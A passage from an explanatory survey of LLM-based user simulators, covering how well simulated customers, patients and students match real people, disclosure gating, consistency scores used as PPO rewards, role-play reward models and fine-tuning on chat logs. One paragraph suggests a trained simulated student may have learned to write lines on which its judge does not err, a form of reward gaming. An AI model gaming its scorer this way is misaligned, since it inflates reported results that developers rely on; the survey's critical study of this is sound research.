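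A good score in one setting also doesn't guarantee a good score in another. HumanLM-opinion, another of the fine-tuned models, came last in Zhou and colleagues' table but practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding. UserLM-8B had the best score for writing, though its training data overlap with the test conversations. The method depends heavily on the descriptions. When the researchers clustered the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible because each simulated conversation had the same goal as a real one. But using descriptions means that a language model determines which differences in behaviour count.

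### Other customers and other agents

A simulator can also represent some people better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had passed every time.

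The agent's average success rate was 50 percent with simulated customers, by construction, and 45.2 percent with the American participants. These averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8 percent of the conversations with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of the simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39.0 percent with people. Some of this pattern would appear even if simulated customers behaved like real ones, because the agent can fail a task five times through bad luck, which makes the task look harder than it is.

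The simulation was less accurate for some groups of participants than for others. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 percent of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. At a given level of difficulty, the simulated success rate was off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was off by 18.9 points for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Luck in sorting the tasks doesn't explain the difference between groups, because they all drew their tasks from the same set. The simulated success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5.

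Even a simulator that matches the right population may have learned only how people behave towards one particular agent. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 897 people who shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a deliberately bad agent, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. Afterwards, participants reviewed each conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn. They reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad agent as with the good one.

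The researchers built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only instructions, including one to quit if it felt too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. The simulators could learn only from conversations with the good agent before they were tested on the bad one, a method the researchers call counterfactual validation.

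In a post about the study, *ConvApparel: Measuring and bridging the realism gap in user simulators*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) report that the simulator with only instructions stayed polite and patient. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. Examples of real behaviour evidently carry some information about how people react to situations the examples don't cover. The size of the shift is less certain because the study's LLM judge exaggerates the difference between the good agent and the bad one.

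Believability was another matter. A classifier that the team had trained to tell human from simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones, including those of the fine-tuned model, whose grammar was too good and whose turns were too predictable. (Developers can also use such a score as a training reward.)

### Borrowing the habits of real users

Telling a model what it gets wrong can reduce some errors and increase others. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But the instructions didn't specify how often real customers are uncertain, and the share of uncertain turns rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for humans. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

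*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of overacting "directive amplification". When told that a customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing, while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. A similar instruction could easily produce Marta's sobbing.

One remedy is to copy the habits of real people. GPT-4o read the WildChat messages of 7,275 users and wrote a profile of each, with up to 15 commands and examples from the user's own messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with "hmm i think the older people" as an example. The examples show the model how far to take each habit.

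The researchers then simulated 600 real conversations with and without the profiles, and a GPT-4o judge compared each version with the original on five dimensions. The profiles raised the match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. Technical knowledge matched about 93 percent of the time either way, so the average for the other four dimensions rose from about 7 to about 33 percent. These increases may overstate the benefit, because in 530 of the 600 cases the profile drew partly on the same conversation that the simulator had to match. The researchers removed the quotations from the profile but kept the commands.

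A writing-style profile can also keep a simulated customer from pursuing its assigned goal. In one τ-bench task, the customer had to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. When given a hesitant user's profile, the simulated customer agreed to cancel at the first attempt. In another task, a terse customer didn't say which bookings to keep, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real customer who wanted to keep two bookings would presumably have said so, even if they were terse.

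On average, the profiles lowered the agent's success rate by 3.2 points in airline tasks and 3.5 in shop tasks, but the change for individual simulators ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3. A lower success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the customers became more realistic.

### Making disclosure depend on the other side

A simulated patient with a realistic writing style may still reveal her whole history unprompted. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which presents a simulator for psychiatric interviews, calls this oversharing a documented problem. Several teams now use disclosure gating, which makes what the simulated person reveals depend on how the other speaker behaves.

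The safest way to prevent early disclosure is to keep sensitive facts from the model until the other speaker has earned them. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes Sam, a virtual patient whose prompt at first contains only neutral topics, such as stress at work. Sensitive facts, such as a suicide in the family, enter the prompt only after the therapist's conduct has raised a score far enough. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses a similar rule for simulated counselling clients, because the model's disclosures were hard to control when it had the full profile from the start. *PatientAct* (2026) ties disclosure to a seven-step scale of trust.

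In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to hold back facts in its prompt. They use a disclosure gate from *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots meant to provide emotional company. Each persona has a list of things the person might say, divided into facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Marta's list, for example, might contain the fire, her shame at being stared at, and her secret relief that she no longer has to run the bakery.

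Her trust starts at level 0, where she may mention only facts. If the chatbot accurately names what she feels, without judging her or smothering the feeling with advice, the level rises to 2 and she may talk about her shame. Keeping this up for at least two exchanges raises it to 3. To reach level 4, the chatbot must also stay with a feeling she has disclosed, without avoiding it or lecturing her. She may reveal the relief only at level 4, and even then she can keep it to herself. A lecture lowers the level by one and makes her guarded about whatever she was about to say. Oddly, a bland reply at level 4 lowers it to 1, but doesn't make her guarded.

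As intended, training increased the difference in how personas responded to good and bad chatbots. With an untrained model, the share of English-language personas who got as far as feelings was only 14 points higher with a considerate chatbot than with one that kept bringing up their sore points. With a trained model, the difference was 68 points. The effect came almost entirely from invented conversations in which the same persona met chatbots that behaved well and badly. A model trained only on real Chinese conversations showed a difference of 8 points. Raters had judged the chatbot good in only about 2 percent of those conversations, so the model had little to learn from.

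The simulator follows a rule that researchers wrote, and the evidence that people follow it is mixed. In 999 real conversations, people tended to disclose deeper things after a gate had opened, but the gates didn't reliably predict how deep a person eventually went. Liu, He and colleagues concede that people may be less inhibited with an AI, which the ladder doesn't represent. When five members of the project team saw a real person's next line beside a simulated one, they mistook the simulated line for the real one in 37.8 percent of judgements, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The simulator had also become too terse, with 53.5 percent of its messages containing eight Chinese characters or fewer, compared with 27.1 percent of people's messages.

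### What matching frequencies leaves out

A simulator can reproduce a population perfectly and still get every individual wrong. Suppose it produces terse, talkative and objecting customers in the right proportions, but the shy personas make the objections and the quarrelsome ones say thank you. The divergence between the simulated and real populations would still be 0. Researchers would have to compare simulated and real people persona by persona to find the fault, and a single conversation per person doesn't show what else that person might have said.

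The measures also cover only features that someone chose to count or that a language model described. A simulated customer may match real ones in politeness, hedging and message length, but still give up on a refund that a real customer would fight for.

These comparisons also cover a narrow range of situations. The participants in τ-bench acted out problems they didn't have, such as a broken air purifier. The people in WildChat did want something, but only from a chatbot. Counterfactual validation shows that a simulator can apply what it learned from a good shop assistant to a bad one, but this is a much smaller step than going from shopping for shoes to losing a bakery.

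## Rewards that score a reply against a written character

A developer who has no records of real people in a situation nearly always has a written persona, so the obvious reward is a score for how well each reply fits that persona. An LLM judge or a reward model can give this score for any character someone can describe, real or invented.

### Three scores for consistency

At NeurIPS 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues presented three consistency scores, each between 0 and 1. All three use the LLM judge's verdict J(x, y), which is 1 if a new line or answer y agrees with a reference x and 0 if it doesn't.

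Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a simulated person's lines that agree with the persona. If P is the persona and r₁, r₂, … are the person's T lines, the score is

(1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

Line-to-line consistency ignores the persona and compares each line with the person's own earlier lines:

(1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), summed over t = 2 to T, with the minimum taken over all i < t.

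Because of the minimum, a conflict with any one earlier line is enough to bring a line's score down to 0.

Suppose the simulated Marta says five things to a customer. According to her persona, she has run the bakery for twenty-two years, gets up at three and never married.

| Marta's line | Agrees with the persona | Agrees with all her earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "I've had the shop twenty-two years." | 1 | – |
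| 2. "I get up at three." | 1 | 1 |
| 3. "My husband does the accounts." | 0 | 1 |
| 4. "He drives the van as well." | 0 | 1 |
| 5. "I never married." | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The fifth line is true, but it is the only one that lowers the line-to-line score. If Marta had kept up the story of her invented husband to the end, her prompt-to-line score would have dropped to 0.4 and her line-to-line score would have risen to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues saw signs of this in their data. As conversations grew longer, the lines from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B agreed less with their personas and more with each model's own other lines, presumably because the false lines agreed with one another.

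The table assumes a judge that follows the conversation. In the experiments, the prompt-to-line judge saw each line on its own. It would probably have passed the fourth line, since "he" could be an employee, and Marta would have scored 0.8.

For question-and-answer consistency, the judge first writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona (five in the experiments). After each line, the simulated person answers all of them, and the judge compares every answer with the correct one. The score is

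(1/(T × K)) × Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), summed over all lines t and all questions k,

where aₖ is the correct answer to question k and âₜₖ is the person's answer after line t. Over five lines, Marta would give 25 answers, and 20 right ones would earn her 0.8. This can reveal a change of belief that no single line makes explicit, such as a socially anxious patient who has slowly come round to large parties. But the model has the persona in front of it when it answers, and models can often answer direct questions about a persona correctly even after they have stopped behaving like it.

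### How well people agree about consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues checked the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, against ratings from thirty people, who scored lines from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent). They counted a rating of 4 or more as "consistent".

| Simulated person | Judge and people: persona | Judge and people: earlier lines | Judge and people: questions | People with each other |
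|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 74.6% | 94.3% | 49.6% | 71.3% |
| Student | 90.0% | 89.8% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Patient | 88.2% | 89.8% | 78.2% | 74.9% |

Two people who call most lines consistent will often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the chat partner, the raters' kappa was 0.213. This implies that they would have agreed on about 64 percent of the lines by chance, not much less than the 71 percent they actually agreed on.

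The paper's text and its tables give different averages. According to the text, the judge agreed with people 76.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.400) and people agreed with each other 69.2 percent of the time (kappa 0.063). Abdulhai and colleagues repeat these figures on their project page. In the tables, the averages are about 80 percent (0.552) and 72.9 percent (0.303). A kappa of 0.063 would mean that people hardly share a notion of consistency, while 0.303 would mean that they share a rough one. One row of the tables also looks wrong. For the chat partner's answers to questions, it lists 49.6 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.504. Agreement that low on a yes-or-no label can't give a kappa that high, so the two numbers must describe different comparisons.

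Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable than the human raters. This doesn't follow if they compared the judge with the raters' consensus, as their description suggests. If each rater is right 85 percent of the time and errs independently, two raters will agree on 74.5 percent of lines (0.85² + 0.15²). An equally accurate judge will agree with a nearly perfect consensus on about 85 percent. These numbers are close to the ones in the tables, so the judge may be about as good as one ordinary rater.

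Some of the judge's verdicts are clearly wrong. The judge must answer YES if a student's line contradicts the persona and NO if it doesn't, which is easy to get backwards. In one published example, a college student who likes to connect different subjects asks how Zeus relates to fate in Greek tragedy. The judge explains that the question suits this way of learning, then answers YES. It makes the same mistake on two more of the student's five lines, so the conversation scores 0.4 although the judge gives no reason to fault it.

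Another student, who is supposed to learn by working through practical cases, scores 1.0 and never proposes a case. The student's first line begins like an assistant's, with "Sure, here's a brief response", and the last line comments on "the teacher's words" as if from outside the conversation.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Developers usually train the assistant and leave the simulated person unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues did the reverse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to play three kinds of people, each talking to a fixed partner:

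- a chat partner with a detailed life story, getting to know a stranger
- a student with one of 27 learning styles, from a primary-school child who needs everything told as a story to a college student who prefers to think alone
- a patient in online therapy, with one of 100 descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from clinical sources

For each role, they first fine-tuned the model on conversations that Llama, Mistral and a small Gemma model had produced. Then they trained it further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They chose this score because it agreed well with the human raters, took less computation than the other two and had exposed more failures in the untrained models.

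PPO repeats the following steps:

1. The simulated person holds a whole conversation with the partner.
2. The judge compares each of the person's lines with the persona and gives it a reward.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect at that point in the conversation. The advantage is, roughly, the actual reward minus this estimate. If the critic expects 0.66, a line that earns 1 has an advantage of 0.34 and a line that earns 0 has an advantage of −0.66.
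4. The training makes lines with a positive advantage more probable and lines with a negative advantage less probable.

PPO limits the size of each change. Let A be the advantage and ρ the new probability of a piece of text divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where "clip" keeps ρ within that range. If A is positive and ε is 0.2, the objective stops increasing once the text has become 20 percent more probable. The model then has to hold new conversations, and the judge has to score them, before the text can become any more probable.

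Rewarding each line separately also makes it easier to locate a fault during training. If a simulated patient speaks thirty lines and recovers implausibly in the fourth, a single grade for the whole conversation would penalize all thirty equally.

The researchers compared PPO with fine-tuning alone and with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from a fixed collection of lines labelled good or bad. They generated 40 new conversations for each role and method. These are the prompt-to-line scores:

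| Simulated person | Untrained | Fine-tuning | KTO | PPO | Relative gain with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |

The last column gives the relative increase in the score. PPO removed about 95 percent of the inconsistent lines for the chat partner, 72 percent for the patient and 97 percent for the student.

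Reinforcement learning was hardly worthwhile for the chat partner. Fine-tuning took about half an hour and reached practically the same score as PPO, which took about ten hours and more hardware. A likely reason is that the fine-tuning data included conversations by Mistral, which already scored 0.955 in this role. Fine-tuning barely changed the student's score and lowered the patient's, so for these two roles, training with the reward brought an improvement that imitating the available conversations could not.

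PPO also reduced drift, at least for the patient. The untrained patient's score fell from 0.738 in 10-line conversations to 0.571 in 60-line ones, while the trained patient's fell only from 0.953 to 0.877. The other roles provide little evidence about drift, since the untrained student's score barely changed with length and the untrained chat partner's rose.

A larger model might make such training unnecessary for easy roles. Without it, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.974 as the chat partner and Qwen3 32B scored 0.989. But as the patient they scored only 0.639 and 0.459, no better than the small model. The assistant's cheerfulness does the most damage in the patient role, and the gain from PPO there is the most valuable of the three.

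It is harder to tell how much of the gain is real. The same judge provided the reward and the final scores. The new conversations used the existing personas, so they don't show how well the model would play a persona it wasn't trained on. For the trained model, the researchers report only the score used as the reward. They write that human ratings of ten lines per role confirmed the improvement, but give no figures.

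The student's score of 0.994 is also suspicious because it is so high. If the judge sometimes confuses YES and NO, even a perfect student should lose points now and then, but the trained student loses almost none. It may have partly learned to write lines on which this particular judge doesn't make that mistake.

### Patients who are allowed to change

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats identity as fixed. Real people change their minds and adapt to the person they are talking to, and the reward may penalize a simulated person for doing the same, even with good reason.

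In one of their own examples, Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager, hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. He brushes the therapist off for four lines. The therapist keeps asking what he might find if he looked closer, and in the fifth line Henry admits he is afraid people will discover he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge marks this line as inconsistent because Henry is reluctant to express emotions. Trainee therapists most need to practise on patients who reluctantly open up after persistent questioning, but this reward will teach the model that Henry should never do so.

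A judge that sees each line alone can't tell Henry's admission from the instant recovery that the training was meant to prevent, because neither matches the description. A judge that also sees the conversation could at least consider whether something had happened to cause the change, as disclosure gates do by a fixed rule.

The reward can also favour reciting the persona over acting on it. Alex, a simulated patient, is an IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who puts his successes down to luck. When he says he feels he is on borrowed time and that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down, the judge finds this inconsistent, on the grounds that Alex attributes success to luck and doesn't fear catastrophe. But someone who thinks he has only been lucky is likely to dread exposure. When Alex later says outright that he has just been lucky, the judge accepts the line. His prompt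 forbids him to repeat his background explicitly, so the reward favours what the prompt forbids.

A chat partner called Anaís gets a perfect score. Her persona is long and specific. She is a social work student from Chicago who has a small sun tattoo on her ankle, reads Neruda and looks for street art. In the published conversation, she says little except that food brings people and cultures together, in slightly different words each time. Nothing she says contradicts the persona, and the score doesn't measure how much of the persona comes through. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that Mistral, the most consistent of their small models, also wrote less varied dialogue than Llama.

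All of these conversations come from the untrained models, so they show what the reward favours, not what training did. The evidence on the trained models is thin. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations per role for various qualities. The trained chat partner scored 96 percent for coherence and 72 percent for adapting to the conversation, while the trained patient scored 50 and 40 percent. These scores are low for a patient whose lines agree with the persona nine times out of ten, but there are no published scores for the untrained patient to compare them with.

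### Learning from people's comparisons

Instructions to a judge must define "in character" in advance, whereas a reward model can learn what it means from people's comparisons of replies.

Suppose a customer praises Marta's bread. In reply A she says, "It's only bread." In reply B she says, "Thank you so much, that means the world to me!" The raters, who have read the persona, prefer A. If A scores d points higher than B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted chance of this preference as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Training the reward model minimises the loss −ln p.

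A model trained so far only on ordinary assistant conversations might score A at 1 and B at 2, which gives p = 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. After some training, the scores might be 2 and 1.5, which gives p = 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. At 3 and 0, p is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. A comparison pushes the scores apart with a force of 1 − p, which falls from 0.73 to 0.38 to 0.05 as the model's scores come to match the raters' preferences.

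The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 103 and 100 fit the comparison as well as 3 and 0. A high score therefore means raters would prefer this reply to the alternatives they were likely to see, which could all have been bad.

When raters disagree about two replies, the reward model learns a small difference between the replies' scores. If seven raters in ten prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(7/3), or about 0.85, higher than B. But a model that only maximises the score will still say A every time, although three raters in ten prefer B.

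### Why general reward models judge role-play badly

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well existing reward models agree with people about role-play. Each test item has a character description, a conversation and two possible next replies. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the reply people preferred higher than the other, so random guessing would get 50 percent right.

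Most of the material came from four existing collections of role-play, including one with characters from 771 books. Where a collection had no second reply, a language model wrote one. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in language technology, then compared the replies in seven categories: storytelling, changes of scene, consistency with the role, following instructions, safety, coherence over several turns, and attractiveness (engaging the user through expressive language).

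| Scorer | Average over seven categories | Role consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B, best general reward model | 70.6% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 69.1% | 66.9% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 67.6% | 66.2% | 62.5% |
| CharacterRM, an earlier reward model for role-play | 61.1% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| OffsetBias 8B, weakest general reward model | 47.2% | 39.4% | 45.6% |
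| RoleRM | 88.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

The general models mostly did better than guessing, but two scored below 50 percent on average, meaning they preferred the rejected reply more often than not. Even a reward that is wrong about three pairs in ten will often reinforce the wrong reply when used to train a simulated person. General ability does not help much, since GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older GPT-4o.

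Ding and colleagues attribute the weakness to the tasks reward models normally handle. In programming or factual questions, one answer is usually better for reasons that can be stated. In role-play, one reply may have the better tone while the other moves the story along, and both are partly right. A reward model trained on helpful answers is also likely to score Marta's effusive thanks higher.

Reward models also score replies less reliably when the character is less familiar. *R4* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared how existing reward models scored main and minor characters. CharacterRM's agreement with people was 0.87 for main characters and 0.61 for minor ones, and its scores for minor characters varied far more between runs. General models had lower agreement overall but showed the same gap. This is probably because pre-training includes plenty of text about famous characters,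 which the reward model can draw on when it scores a reply.

A description or plot summary raised CharacterRM's agreement with people from 0.70 to 0.79, and a reasoning model's from 0.40 to 0.59. Without one, the models' judgments tended to rest on made-up motives or general rules of good writing. Nearly everyone worth simulating in a survey or a clinic, including Marta, is a minor character in this sense. No novel describes them, so the reward model has to fill in whatever the persona omits.

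### RoleRM and the taste of its raters

Ding and colleagues built RoleRM, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. For each turn of a conversation, they generated five replies, which trained annotators ranked from best to worst without scoring them. The reasoning is that people find it easier to compare two replies than to score each one consistently from day to day.

The researchers turned the rankings into pairs in several ways. Comparing only replies next to each other in the ranking gives four pairs from five replies and concentrates on fine distinctions. Comparing the best and worst replies with all the others gives seven pairs, including those annotators are surest about. Using every possible pair gives ten, which conveys the most about the ranking but includes redundant pairs and takes more compute to train on.

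RoleRM averages 88.3 percent, almost 18 points above the best general model. But it scores lowest on role consistency, the category that matters most for keeping a simulated person in character. Based on the percentages, this category contains only 71 pairs, of which RoleRM got 57 right and the best general model got 50.

Part of the reward model's overall lead probably comes from learning one team's standard. The training and test pairs don't overlap, but they come partly from the same collections, and the annotators used the same seven categories for both. CharacterRM, whose developers used other comparisons, did poorly on this test but quite well on main characters in the test by Wang and colleagues. A role-play benchmark score measures how closely a reward model's judgments match those of that benchmark's raters.

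That preference suits fiction better than simulation. RoleRM's annotators were told to favour vivid replies and rank replies lower for "emotional flatness", but people with depression are often emotionally flat, and so is Marta when strangers talk to her. The benchmark's annotators also applied five general standards for assistants, including helpfulness and correctness. A simulated pupil who makes typical mistakes with fractions meets neither standard. The safety category may lower the scores of convincing egoists and villains, whom models already play too gently.

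The benchmark also omits the hardest choices, because Ding and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. For example, Marta at her door might say "Thank you for telling me. Good night" or give a moving speech about the ovens her father built. The short reply is truer to a woman of few words, but the speech is more attractive. The benchmark would exclude this pair, even though a reward for playing a shy person has to be accurate in such cases.

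### A reward model that looks things up

Wang and colleagues' system, R4, is meant to supply the missing knowledge. A language model divides a novel into scenes and notes each character's traits, feelings, relationships and aims. When the reward model compares two replies, it writes out its reasoning and searches these notes as often as needed before choosing the better reply. For example, if a character is asked whether he loves a certain woman, the reward model can look up what has happened between them.

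The researchers trained the reward model itself by reinforcement learning, with the reward

a + 0.1f + 0.1(a × c) − 0.05(1 − a).

Here a is 1 if the verdict matches the known preference and 0 if it doesn't, f is 1 if the output has the required format, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reasoning supports the verdict. A correct, well-argued verdict in the right format earns 1.2, and a correct one whose reasoning supports something else earns 1.1. A wrong verdict in the right format earns 0.05, however well argued, because a is multiplied by c. If the two were added instead, the model could earn more by arguing well for wrong verdicts.

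The model's choices matched human preferences on 87 percent of 1,000 pairs that it hadn't seen in training. This isn't comparable with RoleRM's 88 percent, because the pairs are different. A committee of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and CharacterRM labelled about 10,000 of the roughly 15,000 training pairs, and people labelled only those on which the committee disagreed. Most of the training labels therefore came from the sort of scorer that Wang and colleagues had just shown to be biased towards famous characters. Wang and colleagues tried to offset this bias by including equal numbers of well-known and little-known characters, but that doesn't even out the quality of the labels.

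To train a character, the system generates several replies to the same message and compares every pair. A reply's reward is the share of the other replies that it beats. With five replies in a clear order, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The training method is GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41.

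These numbers are the same whether the five replies are all excellent or all hopeless. If Marta sobs at the door in all five, the highest-scoring reply still gets 1.41, and the training makes that kind of sobbing more probable. A judge that compares each line with the persona could in principle reject all five, but sobbing suits this persona, so it would have no grounds to.

Searching wouldn't help either, because it would only confirm that Marta is shy. R4's method needs a book about the character. For an invented person, the developer would have to write one, and its scenes would show what the developer thinks a baker would do.

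### Fitting the description

A scorer may read the persona, learn from raters or search a novel, but none of these methods measures how often such a person would react this way. Marta's sobbing can therefore earn a high reward even though almost none of the shopkeepers in the invented records sobbed.

*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated shoppers, comes close to measuring this gap. It gives each of 360 personas preferences and dealbreakers that determine which of 468 products the shopper could accept. A shopper passes by buying an acceptable product that the sales agent recommended, or by leaving if the agent recommended none. A program can check this, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The best model, GPT-5.6, passed only 73.1 percent of the time. The sales agent's tone often led the simulated shoppers to buy unsuitable products or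 reject suitable ones.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on conversations about women's clothing and tested it on men's clothing, laptops, watches and games. Fine-tuning raised the average pass rate in these four categories from about 34 to 62 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 65 percent. (The paper gives 41.7 percent as the starting point, but that figure includes women's clothing, where the untrained model did well.) The reinforcement learning rewarded correct decisions most directly. It also rewarded sound reasoning and used a classifier to reward wording that resembled real shoppers'.

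After training, the simulated shoppers' decisions fitted their personas much better, but their speech was slightly less like that of real people. Real shoppers in the comparison data used complete sentences 37 percent of the time, while the model used them about 93 percent of the time before training and about 98 percent after. In their first message, the trained shoppers listed 2.7 more requirements than real shoppers, up from 2.2 more before training.

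Prompting the untrained model to talk more like a person, by contrast, lowered its pass rate over all five categories from 41.7 to 24.9 percent. The simulated shopper sounded more like a customer, using less complete sentences and no longer listing all its requirements at once, but it bought the wrong things.

Suppose a simulated shopper opens by listing her budget, her preferred material and her three dealbreakers in faultless sentences. A judge that compares this message only with her persona description will pass it, because each requirement appears there word for word. Recognizing that the message is unrealistic requires a record of how real shoppers start conversations.

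## Imitating records of real people

A developer who has records of how real shoppers talk can train a model on them directly. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, much as for an assistant but with the roles exchanged. The model reads a transcript up to the point where the human speaks and learns to predict what the human wrote next. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities the model gave to the human's N tokens, the training minimises the loss

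−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, summed over i = 1 to N.

The assistant's words serve only as context and don't count towards the loss. This training needs no judge and no definition of a realistic shopper, because the data already contains shoppers' half-sentences and typing errors.

### Turning chat logs round

Naous, Laban and colleagues (*Flipping the Dialogue*, 2025) trained UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned simulators compared with real users above, on English conversations from WildChat. They started with 478,498 conversations, 81,196 of which used the same prompt template, and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. They trained the model on about 344,000 of these and tested it on conversations by people who weren't in the training data.

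GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. Developers need a goal to give the simulated user a task, but a model given a complete description mostly copies it out. The researchers also added a special token that means the user has left, so a conversation with three user messages gives four training examples, one for each message and one for the departure.

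They first measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 7 equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4 when given the user's goal. Llama 3 8B, post-trained as an assistant and prompted to play the user, had a perplexity of 36.3.

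Other tests looked at behaviour:

| Simulated user | Sounds human | Keeps the user's role | Keeps to the goal | Leaves at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 80.2 | 88.7 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.3 | 38.9 | 71.0 | 1.4 |
| UserLM-8B | 80.2 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 63.5 |
| Real users | 90.2 | – | – | – |

All scores run from 0 to 100. The first is an AI-text detector's average confidence that a person wrote the message. In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulated user that picks an answer fails. GPT-4o failed in about 61 percent of cases, although it was prompted to act as the user. In the goal test, the assistant proposes a different subject, and the simulated user should decline. The last column combines the share of real departures that the model predicted with the share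 of its predicted departures that were right.

The role test has no human baseline, and some real people would surely guess an answer when asked. Still, GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o mini, which suggests that a better assistant can be worse at simulating users.

Assistant training also still affects a simulator after fine-tuning. Naous and colleagues' 8B simulator scored 80 for sounding human when fine-tuned from the Llama base model, which has had only pre-training, but 57 when fine-tuned from the assistant version. The simulator built from the assistant version kept its role and goal at least as well, so its remaining assistant habits were mainly in how it wrote and when it left the conversation.

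The researchers then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 maths and programming tasks with different simulated users. It succeeded in 74.6 percent of conversations when GPT-4o also played the user and in 57.4 percent with UserLM-8B. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but much of the difference arose because UserLM-8B left out information the assistant needed. In maths, the assistant needed all the information in the problem, but UserLM-8B gave only 76.5 percent of it, compared with 97.1 percent for GPT-4o. The success rate fell from 85 to 46 percent in maths and only from 70 to 63 percent in programming.

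The researchers also intervened in these conversations because the raw output wasn't good enough. They discarded messages of more than 25 words, which tended to reveal the whole problem, and stopped the model from leaving the conversation or starting a message with "I", "You" or "Here". No real people attempted the tasks, so neither figure can be compared with a human success rate. On the customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues did give to real people, the four fine-tuned simulators were less realistic than the best prompted ones.

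### Copying the tone and missing the opinion

Single replies from an imitator can be convincing. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed participants a real reply beside one from a simulator trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Participants mistook the simulated reply for the real one 49 percent of the time in chats and 41 percent of the time on Reddit. Random guessing would give 50 percent in both cases.

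But a reply can sound like a person and still express an opinion that person doesn't hold. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on real people's news comments, book reviews, emails and other replies. An LLM judge compared new replies with what each person had written in the same situation. The fine-tuned model averaged 6.5 out of 100, while the same model with only a prompt averaged 9.5. The fine-tuned model's replies matched the users' tone well, but they were too long and frequently took the opposite side.

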